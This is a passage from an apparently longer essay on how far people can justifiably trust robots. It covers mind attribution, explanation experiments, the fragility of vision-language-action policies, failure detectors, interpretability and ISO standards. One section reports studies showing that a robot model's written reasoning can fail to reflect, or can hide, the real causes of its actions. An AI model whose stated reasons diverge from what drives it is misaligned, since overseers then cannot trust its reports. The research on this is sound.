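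The intentional stance stops working when the machine breaks. No sensible belief or desire explains why an arm with a worn gripper pad drops a bracket, and Dennett accepts that people have to go back to the design or physical stance in such cases. With the paused arm, "it is letting me go first" describes yielding well, and "it is looking for another way round" fits replanning. But if the arm has failed, a worker who thinks it is waiting for them will stand there until somebody restarts it.

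### When people see a mind in a robot

People easily attribute intentions to machines. Pohl et al. (2025) cite research in which people attributed them to automatic doors and even to shapes that moved non-randomly. Human features strengthen the tendency. PsyPost's *the presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* reports on research in which people favoured robots with eyes in both their automatic responses and their considered ratings.

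A robot's behaviour also affects whether people see its actions as intentional. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes an experiment in which people watched short videos with the humanoid robot iCub. They became more likely to describe iCub's actions as intentional after it acted like a sociable companion, but not after it acted like a machine. *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, by Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, found signs that people felt agency over the actions of a simple, non-humanoid toy robot, but only if they saw it as a social actor rather than an object. The researchers measured this with temporal binding, the disputed method also used with iCub.

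These effects may be weaker when people meet a robot in person. In the online experiments in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), the way researchers introduced a robot and the way it behaved both changed how much of a mind people attributed to it. Neither had this effect when people met the robot in the real world. The paper suggests that an online experiment shows people only part of an interaction, which makes any single feature stand out. Someone who has worked next to a robot arm for six months has seen much more of its behavior than a participant in an online experiment.

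### Páez's objection

The philosopher Andrés Páez (not the Páez Velázquez who studied ChatGPT users) doubts that reading robots' minds is a good basis for trusting them. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2021) asks whether people really do it, whether it increases their trust, and whether developers should encourage it.

Páez argues that the evidence was insufficient to answer either of the first two questions. A driver who complains that the car "doesn't want to start" probably doesn't think it has desires, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether someone means such a statement literally. Some later evidence weakly links trust to seeing a mind in a robot. Banks found that when people first encountered a humanoid robot, their judgements of its mind, morality and trustworthiness tended to be correlated, but this pattern became unstable in the last of three studies, where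 people met the robot in person. Even a stable pattern wouldn't establish that seeing a mind causes trust, because people might also credit a robot with a mind after deciding that they like it.

Páez's third question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. Even if people do read robots' minds and trust them more as a result, the features that make a robot easier to read in this way may still hide the factors that determine its decisions. The technical methods that reveal those factors don't make the robot easier to read. For example, the worker learns little about what the arm is trying to do from a list of how strongly each part of a camera image influenced a network. Páez suggests that how much opacity people should tolerate depends on how much trust the robot's intended use requires.

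In an invented example, a manufacturer gives the arm a pair of eyes that turn towards the worker's hand just before each stop, so the arm seems to notice the hand and wait. The eyes actually run on a separate system, and the arm stops only because a sensor detects the yellow of the worker's gloves. For a thousand stops, a worker who thinks the arm sees the hand would predict its behaviour as well as one who knows it detects yellow. Without the gloves, the first worker would still expect the arm to stop, but it would hit the hand.

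The best reply to Páez is that a simplified model can still predict well. "It sees my hand" was right a thousand times. People also predict each other without knowing any neuroscience, and a complete description of a network would be useless to somebody with half a second to decide whether to reach for a bracket. Avoiding talk of minds would not have been safer, because the rule "it stops when my hand comes near" fails on the same day as "it sees my hand."

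This reply seems right for ordinary handovers, but a good record could still hide a difference between the robot's apparent purpose and what actually triggers its action. A better design would make the eyes turn only when the safety sensor has detected something. A worker with bare hands would then see that the eyes hadn't moved and have a reason to pull back. A robot can be easy to read without being misleading if its signals depend on the same information as its decisions.

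### When the mind belongs to someone else

Sometimes a person in another building is controlling the robot. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told customers that they could book one of its staff to guide the robot remotely through chores it didn't know. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal*, who tried NEO before the launch, reported that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it during the chores in the demonstration. A guest who sees NEO load the dishwasher may not know about the operator, even though the owner who booked the session does.

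When an operator is controlling NEO, the guest can predict it quite well by assuming that it wants clean dishes, because the operator does. This works less well when NEO acts alone. Suppose an operator does 70 of every 100 chores and succeeds at 98% of them, while the robot does the other 30 alone and succeeds at 60%. Someone who can't tell which chores the operator did sees a robot that succeeds about 87% of the time, and will expect far too much of it when the operator is away.

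The owner doesn't need to know how the robot or the headset works to avoid this mistake. A light that shows who is in control would be enough. The light also matters for more than prediction, because an operator can see into the kitchen and can have good or bad will towards the people in it. An owner can therefore trust or distrust the operator even in Baier's sense.

Researchers use hidden operators too, a technique they call "Wizard of Oz". The robot that led people through the smoke in Georgia Tech's experiment had a hidden operator. The technique is a sensible way to study how people react to a robot that doesn't exist yet, but it can't show that an autonomous robot would deserve the same reaction.

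### Predictability without reasons

If people only need to know what a robot will do, they should work better with a predictable machine even when nobody explains it. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* with 30 people who played a video game in which they shot down missiles to protect cities. A software agent helped them aim, but they could take over the aiming at any time, and only they could fire.

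The agents differed in how well they aimed and in how predictable their errors were. Working alone, a reliable agent hit about 70% of the missiles and an unreliable one about 30%. A predictable agent always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right, while an unpredictable one missed in any direction. Daronnat and colleagues adjusted the agents so that, at each level of reliability, the predictable and unpredictable ones did about equally well alone.

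| | Reliable, predictable | Reliable, unpredictable | Unreliable, predictable | Unreliable, unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 82% | 72% | 60% | 58% |
| Seconds the person aimed, out of 90 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| Workload score | 9.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Trust, from 1 to 11 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With a reliable agent, predictability raised both trust and the number of missiles destroyed by 0.86 standard deviations, and lowered workload by 0.62. Participants could correct for the agent's aiming too high without knowing why it did so. But they knew its purpose from the start, so they were learning a pattern in how it pursued a goal they already understood.

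The extra trust in the predictable agent was arguably deserved. Both reliable agents performed equally well alone, but the predictable one was more useful to a person who could compensate for its errors. Someone who judged the extra trust only by the agents' hit rates when working alone would wrongly call it overtrust.

Predictability did not increase trust in the unreliable agents, which counts against the idea that trust is only the precision of beliefs about a partner. People did slightly worse with either of these agents than the 64% they managed without help. The test isn't decisive, because all the imperfect agents also had some random scatter in their aim, and ratings near the bottom of the scale leave little room for a difference. The agents were also on a screen, so they posed no physical risk.

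### What an explanation changes

People may need a reason when a robot suddenly stops following a pattern they have learned. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They had to reach a supply drop in time while counting barrels that might contain explosives. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, but during the mission it turned off the planned route because the river had apparently dried up.

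The robot gave half the participants spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river was dry. It said nothing to the other half when it turned. Some participants in each group then learned that the team had arrived two minutes early. The others learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

Kox and colleagues measured trust by asking people to rate the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale. Right after the detour, people who had heard the explanation rated it 1.2 points higher than those who hadn't. By the end of the mission the gap was 0.8 points, and the outcome had a larger effect, with ratings 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. The effects of explanation and outcome were independent, so the explanation didn't make people noticeably more forgiving of failure. It also didn't increase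 workload or make people worse at counting barrels.

The updates had made no difference during training, when the robot did what everyone expected. This suggests that people want an explanation mainly when a robot does something unexpected. It also seems less likely that they simply preferred a robot that talked, though the experiment can't rule this out for the detour. Kox and colleagues didn't test a robot that announced "right turn" without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether people needed to know why the robot was turning or only that it was going to turn.

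The explanation was the same whether or not the riverbed turned out to be passable. People heading for quicksand were told that the river had dried up, and before they learned the outcome, they trusted the robot about as much as people whose riverbed really was dry. The explanation raised trust without helping anyone tell a good detour from a bad one. Participants also had to stay with the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have relied on it if they could have taken the bridge.

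*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) found better evidence of calibration. In its online experiment, people worked through a maze with one of three versions of a robot. One was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one mimicked theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to oneself and others. The theory-of-mind version influenced people's decisions and brought their trust closer to what the robot's competence justified. The comparison with technical explanations suggests that how a robot explains itself matters, as well as whether it does. But as *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out, the experiment used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a person secretly controls the robot, so the result may not carry over to a robot that has to work out for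 itself what a person believes.

Hellou and colleagues built a robot that did this without a hidden operator, but the results were disappointing. In their experiment, 98 people watched coloured balls go into three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, an experimenter swapped two of the balls. Participants then asked the humanoid robot Pepper to point to the balls in a certain order. Pepper explained to 50 of them that a ball was no longer where they thought it was, and went along with the mistake for the other 48.

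Of the 50 people whom Pepper corrected, 42 rejected the correction, although it was right. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how well they thought it had taken their beliefs into account. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Still, so many rejections are hard to dismiss. The participants had seen the balls go into the boxes and hadn't seen anyone move them, so they had good reason to believe their own eyes over a robot they had just met. Pepper might have persuaded more people by opening the box.

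### Larger reviews, without robots

Two meta-analyses cover many more people, but mostly or entirely in other settings. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability would then account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, but it is weak by the scale they use.

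The results also varied between studies. From the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be from about 0.01 to 0.38. They don't report a separate figure for robots. Like the meta-analyses of trust in robots, theirs doesn't measure whether the system deserved the trust. They quote a warning by Rudin and colleagues that understanding a model may also lead people to distrust it, which would be good if the model were bad.

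*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines whether explanations help people make correct decisions. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, with tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and deciding whether a mushroom is edible. None of the tasks involved working with a robot.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect on performance, in standard deviations |
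|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the AI's answer. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people without them, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the factors behind an answer, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

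Explaining a robot may still be useful despite this. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's own prediction, because they were hard to compare with the rest, but that task is close to what the worker at the bench has to do. Someone judging whether a mushroom is poisonous uses the AI as only one source of evidence, while a worker reaching for a bracket wants to know what the machine itself will do next.

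### Explanations that separate good cases from bad ones

Some of the studies Haag summarises found that explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the AI when it gave an explanation, regardless of how accurate the explanation was. Other studies had better results. In one of the mushroom studies, by Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, explanations improved both people's decisions and how well they calibrated their trust. Reingold and colleagues reduced overreliance by showing people arguments both for and against the AI's answer. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a simple confidence score helped people calibrate their trust but didn't improve their decisions.

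An invented example suggests why the results vary. Suppose the arm drops 10 of every 100 brackets, and a screen above it shows a reason for each delivery. If the screen always reads "bracket needed for next order", the message is true and may be reassuring, but the chance of a drop when it appears is still 10%. If the screen instead reads "poor view of bracket edge" before 8 of the 10 drops and 5 of the 90 successful deliveries, the chance of a drop is 8 in 13 (about 62%) when that message appears and 2 in 87 (about 2%) when it doesn't.

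An explanation can improve calibration only if it tends to differ when the machine is about to fail. Kox and colleagues' robot gave the same reason before success and failure, so the reason could only raise trust, not calibrate it. The message about the next order gives a purpose, and the one about the bracket's edge gives part of a mechanism, but a warning light with the same track record would be just as informative about whether the machine will fail. The worker might still find the explanation more useful, because it suggests what to do, such as turning the bracket over or cleaning the camera.

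All this assumes that the robot's stated reason is connected to what it does. That connection is easy to ensure when a programmer has written the rule, but much harder with a learned policy.

### When a regularity is enough

People doing routine work can mostly manage without knowing why a robot acts. In a study by Daronnat and colleagues, players got used to an agent that always aimed too high. Similarly, an explanation with every delivery would only distract a worker who takes the same bracket from the same robot arm 400 times a day.

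How long people can predict a robot's actions from its past behaviour depends partly on what they ask it to do. Kox and colleagues distinguish delegating single actions, such as "go left", from delegating a set procedure or a whole goal. A robot that carries out single actions or a fixed procedure behaves in regular ways that people can learn. If people give it only a goal, they are asking it to adapt when circumstances change, so they should expect it to break its own patterns. The more useful this freedom is, the less they can predict the robot's next movement from its past ones.

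The dry river shows what each kind of knowledge can do in a new situation. A soldier who had learned only that the robot crosses at the bridge would have been surprised when it turned away from the bridge. One who knew that its purpose was to reach the supply drop quickly could have made sense of the turn, and perhaps predicted it. But neither could have known whether the riverbed would hold without also knowing how the robot decides that a river is dry, and whether it can tell firm ground from quicksand.

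That person could be an engineer instead of the soldier. The engineer could find out beforehand and program the robot to stay on the bridge whenever it can't test the ground, or at least to warn the team that it hasn't. At the bench, the worker could likewise leave the mechanism to an engineer until something changes, such as the part, the worker's gloves or the software. The worker can then only guess that the arm will behave as before, and needs to hear from someone who knows what its behaviour depends on.

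## Can a robot run by machine learning earn justified confidence?

An engineer who wrote the rules for a robot arm can tell workers what its behaviour depends on. If the arm stops for hands closer than 30 centimetres, the program contains the number 30, and the release notes can mention any change to it. If the arm is controlled by a trained network instead, the engineer can describe the examples it learned from, but no single number in the network represents a rule about hands.

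### From a camera image to a movement

Many of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a network that had learned from images and text on the internet and trained it to produce robot movements. When researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can towards a photo of the singer. She had never appeared in its robot data, so someone who had studied only that data could not have predicted what the robot would do.

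Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains such models using π0.5, a popular one from the company Physical Intelligence. Suppose the worker at the bench says "hand me a bracket". Software turns the words, the camera images and the arm's joint positions into lists of numbers. The network multiplies these by stored weights, adds more stored numbers, and passes the results through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It repeats this over many layers, and the last layers produce a short series of movements. The arm carries out the first few, then the process starts again with a new image. In the *FailureSpot* (2026) experiments, an older model, π0, planned 50 steps at a time, and the robot carried out five before planning again.

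An engineer can inspect every number in this process and still not know what the arm will do in a new scene. A very small policy shows why. Suppose it picks the bin with the higher score, where

score = *a* × (contents look like brackets) + *b* × (bin is on the left)

and each bracketed term is 1 if true and 0 if false. If the brackets were on the left in every training example, a policy with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 does exactly as well in training as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. When someone swaps the bins, the first policy reaches right for the brackets and the second reaches left and brings back a hinge.

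If the model controlling the arm had only two parameters, the engineer could tell from them which policy the arm has. But π0.5 has 3.6 billion parameters (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *IndustrialVLA-Bench*), and the effect of each depends on the others and on the image. The practical way for the engineer to identify the policy is to swap the bins and watch what the arm does.

### Opaque but regular, documented but erratic

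Opacity and unpredictability are different problems. Suppose a documented rule halts a robot arm whenever its sensor measures a hand as closer than 30 centimetres, and the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If a hand is actually 31 centimetres away, about 31% of measurements will trigger a stop. A worker who knows both the rule and the size of the errors may still be unable to predict the next stop.

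A learned policy can behave quite regularly even when its workings are opaque. Wang, Rao and colleagues ran each of six released models three times through 2,000 simulated tasks of a familiar kind. Average success was between 96.5% and 98.1%, and each model's average varied by less than one percentage point between runs. Anyone could have forecast the models' success rates in those conditions without being able to read their rules. A worker also needs to know how far the conditions can change before the forecast becomes unreliable.

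### What small changes do

The tasks come from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies these tasks by moving the camera, starting the robot in a different pose, rearranging the objects, or changing the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background or the image quality. The table's first row gives that paper's results for π0, and the other rows give results from Wang, Rao and colleagues for three newer models.

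| Model | Familiar scenes | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 80% | 61% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 71% | 75% | 97% | 86% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 98% | 64% | 38% | 95% | 84% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98% | 40% | 56% | 95% | 89% |

The newer models are much less fragile, but success in familiar scenes hardly predicts success in altered ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score of the six in familiar scenes but only the fifth-highest average across the six kinds of change that didn't involve wording. The researchers still list its results as awaiting verification. The effect of rewording is also hard to measure. On a second, harder set of paraphrases, the six models succeeded between 51% and 82% of the time.

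A model can also seem robust to rewording because the words have little effect on it. When Fei and colleagues gave one model a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for alphabet soup, models tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. *Leap-VLA* (2026), which presents a recent model, describes the same kind of failure, in which the robot returns to its training task after the instruction changes.

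Real policies can also make the mistake of the hypothetical policy that learned "left" instead of "bracket". In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the positions of objects cut the success rates of two related policies to 0% on all five tasks. *MESA* (2026) found that π0.5 performed comparatively well with new positions, while π0 and GR00T-N1.6 got much worse. Unfamiliar objects lowered success rates more evenly across the models.

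Engineers can often fix a weakness once they know about it. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that training on varied scenes raised a model's success rate with a moved camera from 58% to 95%. But someone has to think of a change before engineers can train for it, and the weaknesses found in one model may not apply to the next. Changes in lighting did the least damage to the six models that Wang, Rao and colleagues tested, while extreme lighting was one of the two weakest categories for *Leap-VLA*.

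Nearly all of these figures come from simulation. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared simulated and real robots on five tasks and found that simulation captured the general trends but did not predict the exact success rates. Tests on real robots also show large differences between tasks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested robots with the camera in a position not used in training. After ordinary training on several views, they succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand. After training with a new method, they succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts at that task and in all 30 at a task with a laptop lid.

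Robots from leading companies also perform unevenly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the company's own test results for the model's July predecessor. A humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Someone who had watched it remove a bulb could reasonably have expected it to install one too.

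Results with people nearby are more encouraging. *HABIT* (2026) trained robots on examples that included people in the workspace. New clothing or a new background lowered success only modestly. In one test under unfamiliar conditions, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of the 46 cases where its movements conflicted with a person's. With so few cases, though, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%, which would be acceptable only if the collisions were harmless.

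### Why an update can undo what a worker has learned

Suppose 10 of every 100 parts are oily and another 10 are shiny. With its current software, the arm drops half of the oily parts and nothing else, so it delivers 95%. The worker has noticed this and fetches the oily parts by hand, so the arm handles the other 90 and drops none. An update then fixes the oil problem but makes the arm drop 4 of the 10 shiny parts. The arm can now deliver 96% overall, and the supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement. But the worker still fetches the oily parts by hand, so the number of parts dropped rises from zero to four.

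Figures from Wang, Rao and colleagues suggest that if a factory replaced the robot model π0.5 with Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the success rate would rise by about 1.6 percentage points in familiar scenes but fall by 30 points after someone bumped the camera.

Hand-written software can also get worse after an update, but its programmers can usually list the rules they changed. Retraining can alter weights that the network uses for every part, so nobody can tell from even a complete list of the changed numbers which behaviors have changed. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that people's mental models go out of date as learned systems change. A user may still expect the robot to perform as it did on the first day, even after its policy has improved.

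The supplier can keep some of the old evidence relevant by running the new version through all the old tests before release. These would catch a problem with shiny parts only if they included shiny parts. The worker's own record was useful because it covered that bench, with its lamp and bins, but it was made with software that the arm no longer runs.

### Alarms that warn of failure

A robot could make up for some of this by warning people when it is likely to fail. Researchers have built many failure detectors, which look for different signs. According to the survey in *VLA-Scope* (2026), *SAFE* (2025) trains small networks to recognise failing runs from the main model's internal activity. FIPER checks whether the scene is unfamiliar and how scattered the planned movements are. A third approach compares successive plans. If a robot plans 50 steps, executes five and plans again, the two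 plans overlap for 45 steps, and a large difference between them over those steps suggests uncertainty in the policy.

A detector turns such signs into a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to set off the alarm. A common method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of a set of successful runs would have triggered a false alarm. *ActProbe* (2026) chose 15% for a test on a humanoid robot.

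If that false-alarm rate held at the bench, it would be a nuisance. Suppose the arm fails in 10 of 100 handovers, and the alarm catches 8 of the failures. It also sounds in 15% of the 90 good handovers, which is 13 or 14 times, so fewer than four in ten alarms are correct. If a better arm with the same alarm fails only once in 100 handovers, about one in twenty alarms is correct. False alarms make people less likely to use a robot, so a fairly good detector could make a very good robot less useful.

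The threshold's guarantee also holds only while new runs resemble the ones used to set it. *ActProbe* set the threshold entirely in simulation, then tested the detector on a real robot with two unfamiliar objects, 12 times each. This is a demanding but small test of transfer. A detector that made no mistakes in 12 trials could still have a true error rate of about 22%.

Detectors have more trouble identifying what is going wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could name the type of failure on a real robot, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three versions were right 54% to 57% of the time on tasks from training, but only 13% to 22% of the time on new ones. The detector was therefore about as accurate as guessing on the tasks where a worker has the least experience to go on.

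Timing is another difficulty. *FailureSpot* compares the moment of the alarm with the moment the run started to go wrong, because an alarm that sounds after the robot has dropped a part is too late. Innovation Post reports that the reasoning model in the Gemini Robotics 2 family correctly identified when an action should stop or was complete in 91% of cases, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second covers 24 centimetres in that time. This is good enough for deciding when to start the next job, but protecting a worker whose hand is in the way would require a faster response.

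Some errors may set off no alarm. An arm that has learned to reach left will keep making the same plan after someone swaps the bins, so a check that compares successive plans will find no disagreement. A detector for unfamiliar scenes might pick up the swap, unless both bins still look ordinary.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by studying its internal activity. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "gripper about to close". *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) looks for features that line up with events in recordings of the robot's behaviour. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the robot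 acts differently. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) credits Häon and colleagues with introducing this kind of steering for vision-language-action models in 2025.

Such methods could help with an arm that stops for yellow gloves but not for bare hands. An engineer might find a feature that is active whenever something yellow is near the gripper, then suppress it and watch the arm fail to stop. That would expose the problem before anyone reached near the arm with bare hands. However, the engineer would have to know which feature to look for, and the network may not contain such a clean one. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* cautions against assuming clean features, because a policy can succeed at a task without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

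Simpler interventions can reveal a lot about how a model works. Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames to find out why changes in lighting did so little harm to some models. Three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks, but with both cameras blacked out they succeeded in almost none. The wrist camera evidently provided much of the information they needed. The researchers learned this without decoding the models' weights, and a factory could use the finding, for example by keeping the wrist camera clean.

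### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Some newer models write out a plan or reasoning before the robot moves. A screen could show this text to the worker, who might take it as the reason for the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap" between such a plan and the results of the robot's movements.

Researchers can test whether a robot's written reasoning guides its actions by changing the text and watching what the robot does. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) did this in simulation with a model called DeepThinkVLA. The model succeeded in 89% of tasks with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish in its place, and 91% with no reasoning at all. The text had some influence, since removing it changed about 19% of the actions and replacing it with gibberish changed about 22%. But correcting the reasoning did not reliably change the actions in the way the correction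 called for. A worker who read DeepThinkVLA's reasoning would have learned little about what the model was going to do.

Other models depend much more on their text. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), giving a small model an empty or contradictory plan lowered its success rate by 40 to 45 percentage points. The DeepThinkVLA result therefore does not hold for all learned policies, and buyers would need this kind of test for each model.

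Even when a model's written plan drives a robot's movement, the plan may leave out why the model chose it. A robot arm could write "hand near gripper, stop" only because it detected yellow, and then stop because of that sentence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that current training methods allow reasoning that hides the real causes of an action. They trained a model with a critic that rewarded reasoning for matching the scene and for being consistent from step to step. On an artificial test set, this made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as a leading alternative. They describe the critic's score as a stand-in for faithfulness, and reasoning that is consistent and fits the scene could still give the wrong cause for an action.

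Telling the worker what the arm will do next is more useful than telling them why. If the screen reads "next: hinge", the worker can check it a few seconds later, and after a few hundred handovers will know how often the screen is right. Checking a stated reason takes an experiment, which is the manufacturer's job.

### A proposal for teaching people a robot's limits

Pagliarani and colleagues bring several of these concerns together in a framework for robots that work near people. They argue that a claim of trustworthiness needs evidence of three things:

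- **Safety** means keeping the risk of physical harm within limits that suit the person and the task, including when something goes wrong.
- **Behavioural intelligibility** means that the robot's motion is both predictable and legible.
- **Perceptual alignment** means that people's beliefs about what the robot can do match what it can actually do.

A robot can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A soft arm may be too weak to hurt anyone, yet look so gentle that people expect it to handle a full cup more carefully than it can.

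For safety, they propose measuring the margin between the contact force *F* and the largest force that is acceptable for that person:

margin = 1 − *F*/*F*max

If the limit is 100 newtons and the arm presses with 60, the margin is 0.4. Because the robot can't predict a person's movements exactly, it should estimate a cautious lower bound on the margin. If the designers accept a 1% risk of exceeding the limit, the robot should act only when it predicts that the margin will stay above zero in at least 99% of cases, and otherwise switch to a safer behaviour. To measure perceptual alignment, researchers would ask people how often they think the robot succeeds and compare their answers with its measured success rate.

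Their most practical idea is "capability onboarding", in which people learn a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. They note that drivers of partly automated cars now tend to discover the limits by watching the system fail. At the bench, a trainer could have a new worker watch the arm handle dry and oily brackets, then move the camera and let the worker see how that affects the arm.

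The trainer would have to stage the failures, because if the arm drops 1% of its brackets, a session of 60 ordinary handovers has only about a 45% chance of including a drop. To stage them, someone must know what makes the arm fail, and for a learned policy that knowledge is incomplete. The trainer would also have to repeat the session after every update that changed the arm's weaknesses. Pagliarani and colleagues present the framework as a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that such onboarding leads people to rely on robots more appropriately.

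### What the safety standards cover

Safety standards deal mainly with the first of the three requirements. ISO 10218-1 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025) sets requirements for industrial robots, including emergency stops, limits on speed and stopping distance, and a test of the maximum force of certain robots. A companion standard, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), covers the finished application, including the distance between person and robot, limits on contact, and how to check that an installation meets them. The contact limits differ for a robot that clamps a hand and one that merely pushes an arm aside, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains.

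These requirements concern hazards, so an arm could meet them and still bring the wrong part every time. They call for status indicators and user instructions, which can help the worker tell one kind of stop from another. But the worker must still judge whether the arm will manage an oily bracket, whether it has interpreted a reworded request correctly, and whether last night's update changed its behavior. Benchmark scores aren't enough either, since Wang, Rao and colleagues warn that their results must not serve as safety certification.

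The companion standard also notes that risks vary with a robot's programs, use and maintenance. By that reasoning, a new learned policy could change the risk of an application even if the arm and the bench stayed the same. The employer would then have to check whether the old assessment was still valid.

Both standards apply to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, where the people present are working adults. ISO excludes consumer products and service robots in public places from ISO 10218-1. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, from 2014. In June 2026 ISO listed a replacement for that standard as a final draft awaiting approval.

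These documents don't fully cover humanoids in factories. BSI explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Cutting the power makes most robot arms stop where they are, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop could make it fall on somebody. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, concluded that the current standards were not designed for humanoids. ISO is writing a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, but in June 2026 it was still at the committee stage. A second part, on integrating such robots into workplaces, is to follow.

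### Reduce the opacity or limit the harm

Some people would conclude that nobody should have to work beside a robot run by a learned policy until engineers can explain what the policy does. Their best argument is that an engineer who knows the mechanism can foresee failures that no test has covered, which is also the argument against relying on a record alone.

Requiring people to understand a robot's inner workings before they trust it seems too strict as a general rule. No current method lets an engineer read a network with billions of weights well enough to predict its behaviour in a new scene, and the text some models produce about themselves is an unreliable substitute. People also work safely beside many things whose workings nobody present could explain.

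The alternative is to limit what the robot can do and have it accurately signal when its output is uncertain. If a separate controller caps the arm's speed and force, those limits hold however often the network is wrong, and people can verify the cap without understanding the network. Capping speed and force doesn't make every task safe, though. ISO's examples include a robot that handles a hot metal bolt, which can injure a person however slowly it moves.

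The second half is much weaker, because detectors have the most trouble in unfamiliar situations, where a warning is most valuable. Until they improve, robots may have to rely on a cruder signal, such as a light that comes on whenever the camera has moved, the part is not on a tested list, or the software has changed since the last check. The light would show that the arm's record no longer applies, without predicting whether the arm will fail.

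For an arm at a fixed bench, with known parts, a force limit and a locked software version, a good record under tested conditions is enough to justify confidence in what it does there, even if the network remains opaque. Interpretability would still help engineers decide which conditions to test. For a humanoid that moves around a home, no list of tested conditions would stay complete for long, because furniture, lighting and requests change every day. Factory conditions also change, though to a lesser degree. Keeping them fixed makes the arm's record meaningful to the worker, but gives up much of the flexibility that made a learned policy attractive.
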